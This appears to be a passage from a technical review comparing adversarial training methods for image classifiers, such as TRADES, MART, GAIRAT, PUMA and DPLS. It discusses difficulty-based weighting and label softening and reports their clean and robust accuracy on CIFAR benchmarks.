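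Raising the label weight from 1 to 1.5 on the hard group increased clean accuracy significantly but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also lowered clean accuracy a lot. The same changes on the easy group had little effect. Lowering the robustness weight on the hard group raised clean accuracy more, and reduced robust accuracy less, than lowering it on the easy group. Raising it was more worthwhile on the easy group.

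Ge and colleagues therefore rank all $M$ training images by $c$ in every epoch, starting with the hardest, and give the image at rank $k$ a robustness weight of

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\min}+(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\frac{k-1}{M-1}.$$

If the weight for resisting attacks ranges from 1 to 15, the hardest image gets a weight of 1, an image of middle difficulty gets 8, and the easiest gets 15. The network still has to learn the hard image's label at full weight, but it has to resist attacks mainly on images where it can.

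In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these weights gave TRADES higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Ge and colleagues measured this trade-off only with 20-step PGD. They used AutoAttack to evaluate single-step training, which takes less computation but in which robustness can suddenly collapse to zero. For single-step training, they used smaller attack steps on hard images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of GradAlign, a single-step method, from 75.96% to 76.50% and its robust accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58%. FastAT, another single-step method, gained 13 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.7 points of robust accuracy, and its robustness no longer collapsed.

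### Training harder on the images a network gets wrong

An older line of work gave hard images more emphasis. Yisen Wang and colleagues (2020) designed misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) after an experiment described in the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They trained a network with ten-step PGD until it classified 87% of its training images correctly, then repeated the training but left the misclassified 13% unaltered. Robust accuracy dropped drastically, but it fell only slightly when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unaltered.

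MART's loss for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)+\gamma\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms reward a high probability for the correct class and a low one for its strongest rival. The third penalizes changes in the network's probabilities under attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which captures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its weight grows as the network does worse on the unaltered image. With $\gamma=6$, the value that *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) takes from the original work, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.3, and one at 0.2 gets 4.8.

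This weighting is the reverse of the one Ge and colleagues recommend. But the weighted term contains no label, so the weighting does not simply make the network fit the labels of hard images more strictly. If the network takes a blurred cat for a dog, the penalty is smallest when it also takes the attacked version for a dog. Liu and colleagues use a similar term when fine-tuning networks and argue that, for hard images, the network's own output is an easier target than the label. *A3T* (2022) argues that MART has a disadvantage because it surrounds a misclassified image with new samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. It proposes altering such images to lower the loss instead, much like PUMA's negative budgets.

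PUMA's results also conflict with the experiment that motivated MART. Maroto and Frossard cut the budget almost to zero for images that the network always misclassified, and robust accuracy rose by half a point. Their training set included a million generated images, so their network could presumably learn robustness from other examples, which may explain part of the difference.

The ranking of methods here also depends on the test attack. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, MART scored 59.05% under PGD, slightly above TRADES at 58.46%. Under A³, MART scored 52.19% and TRADES 54.08%. MART's clean accuracy, 83.90%, was also lower than that of TRADES. Although MART emphasizes hard images, it still gained from the softer labels that DPLS gives them. Adding DPLS raised its accuracy under A³ to 53.18% and left its clean accuracy nearly the same.

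*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) applies the emphasis to the whole loss. Its method, GAIRAT, is the one that looked robust under PGD but not under AutoAttack in the tests by Dong and colleagues. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), GAIRAT uses the number of PGD steps needed to break an image as a proxy for its distance to the decision boundary, on the idea that images near the boundary deserve a larger penalty. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), the weights average 1 over the training set, and all images are weighted equally early in training, before the distances are informative.

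Liu and colleagues cite further work that broke GAIRAT with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence. They take GAIRAT's failure as evidence that networks should not fit hard images more closely.

### Moving along the trade-off or shifting it

If a method raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, a higher TRADES weight might have had the same effect. Comparing methods at nearly equal clean accuracy avoids this ambiguity. Lee and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the target for the hardest image, from 0.9 down to 0.1, which provides several such comparisons on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under A³.

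| Training method and alternative | Result of the alternative | Closest DPLS result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ordinary labels | 87.19% / 51.80% | 87.25% / 53.17% (λ = 0.7) |
| PGD, loss weighted by difficulty | 86.10% / 53.20% | 86.09% / 54.29% (λ = 0.3) |
| PGD, hardest 20% deleted | 84.70% / 53.36% | 85.20% / 53.92% (λ = 0.1) |
| TRADES, hardest 10% deleted | 84.07% / 54.64% | 84.06% / 55.38% (λ = 0.1) |

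DPLS had higher robust accuracy in every pair, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. PGD training with $\lambda=0.3$ also had slightly higher clean and robust accuracy (86.09% and 54.29%) than TRADES with ordinary labels (85.66% and 54.08%). On this evidence, softer labels improve the trade-off by about a point, though the comparison slightly favours DPLS because the pairs were chosen after the fact as the best matches from several settings. Softening also has a limit, since lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 with PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 1.9 points without improving robust accuracy.

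With the normal budget in its formula raised to 10/255, PUMA reached 90.04% clean and 58.55% robust accuracy, compared with 87.87% and 58.57% for TRADES. Gaining 2.2 points of clean accuracy at almost the same robust accuracy is a real improvement in the trade-off, provided that it holds under an attack stronger than C&W. Changing the budget within PUMA then trades one accuracy for the other, since 6/255 gave 91.54% clean and 56.71% robust accuracy. On the ImageNet-21K images, PUMA gained 5.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.5 points of robust accuracy before any images were deleted. Without results for TRADES at a lower weight or budget, it is unclear whether this was also an improvement in the trade-off.

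The benefit of softer labels shrinks when generated images have already reduced memorization. Lee and colleagues added DPLS to robust self-training with a million generated images. Softening the labels of all the images raised robust accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.82% to 84.43%. Softening only the generated images' labels raised robust accuracy to 57.62% and clean accuracy to 85.20%. The latter two gains are under 0.4 points each, and Lee and colleagues do not report the variation between runs.
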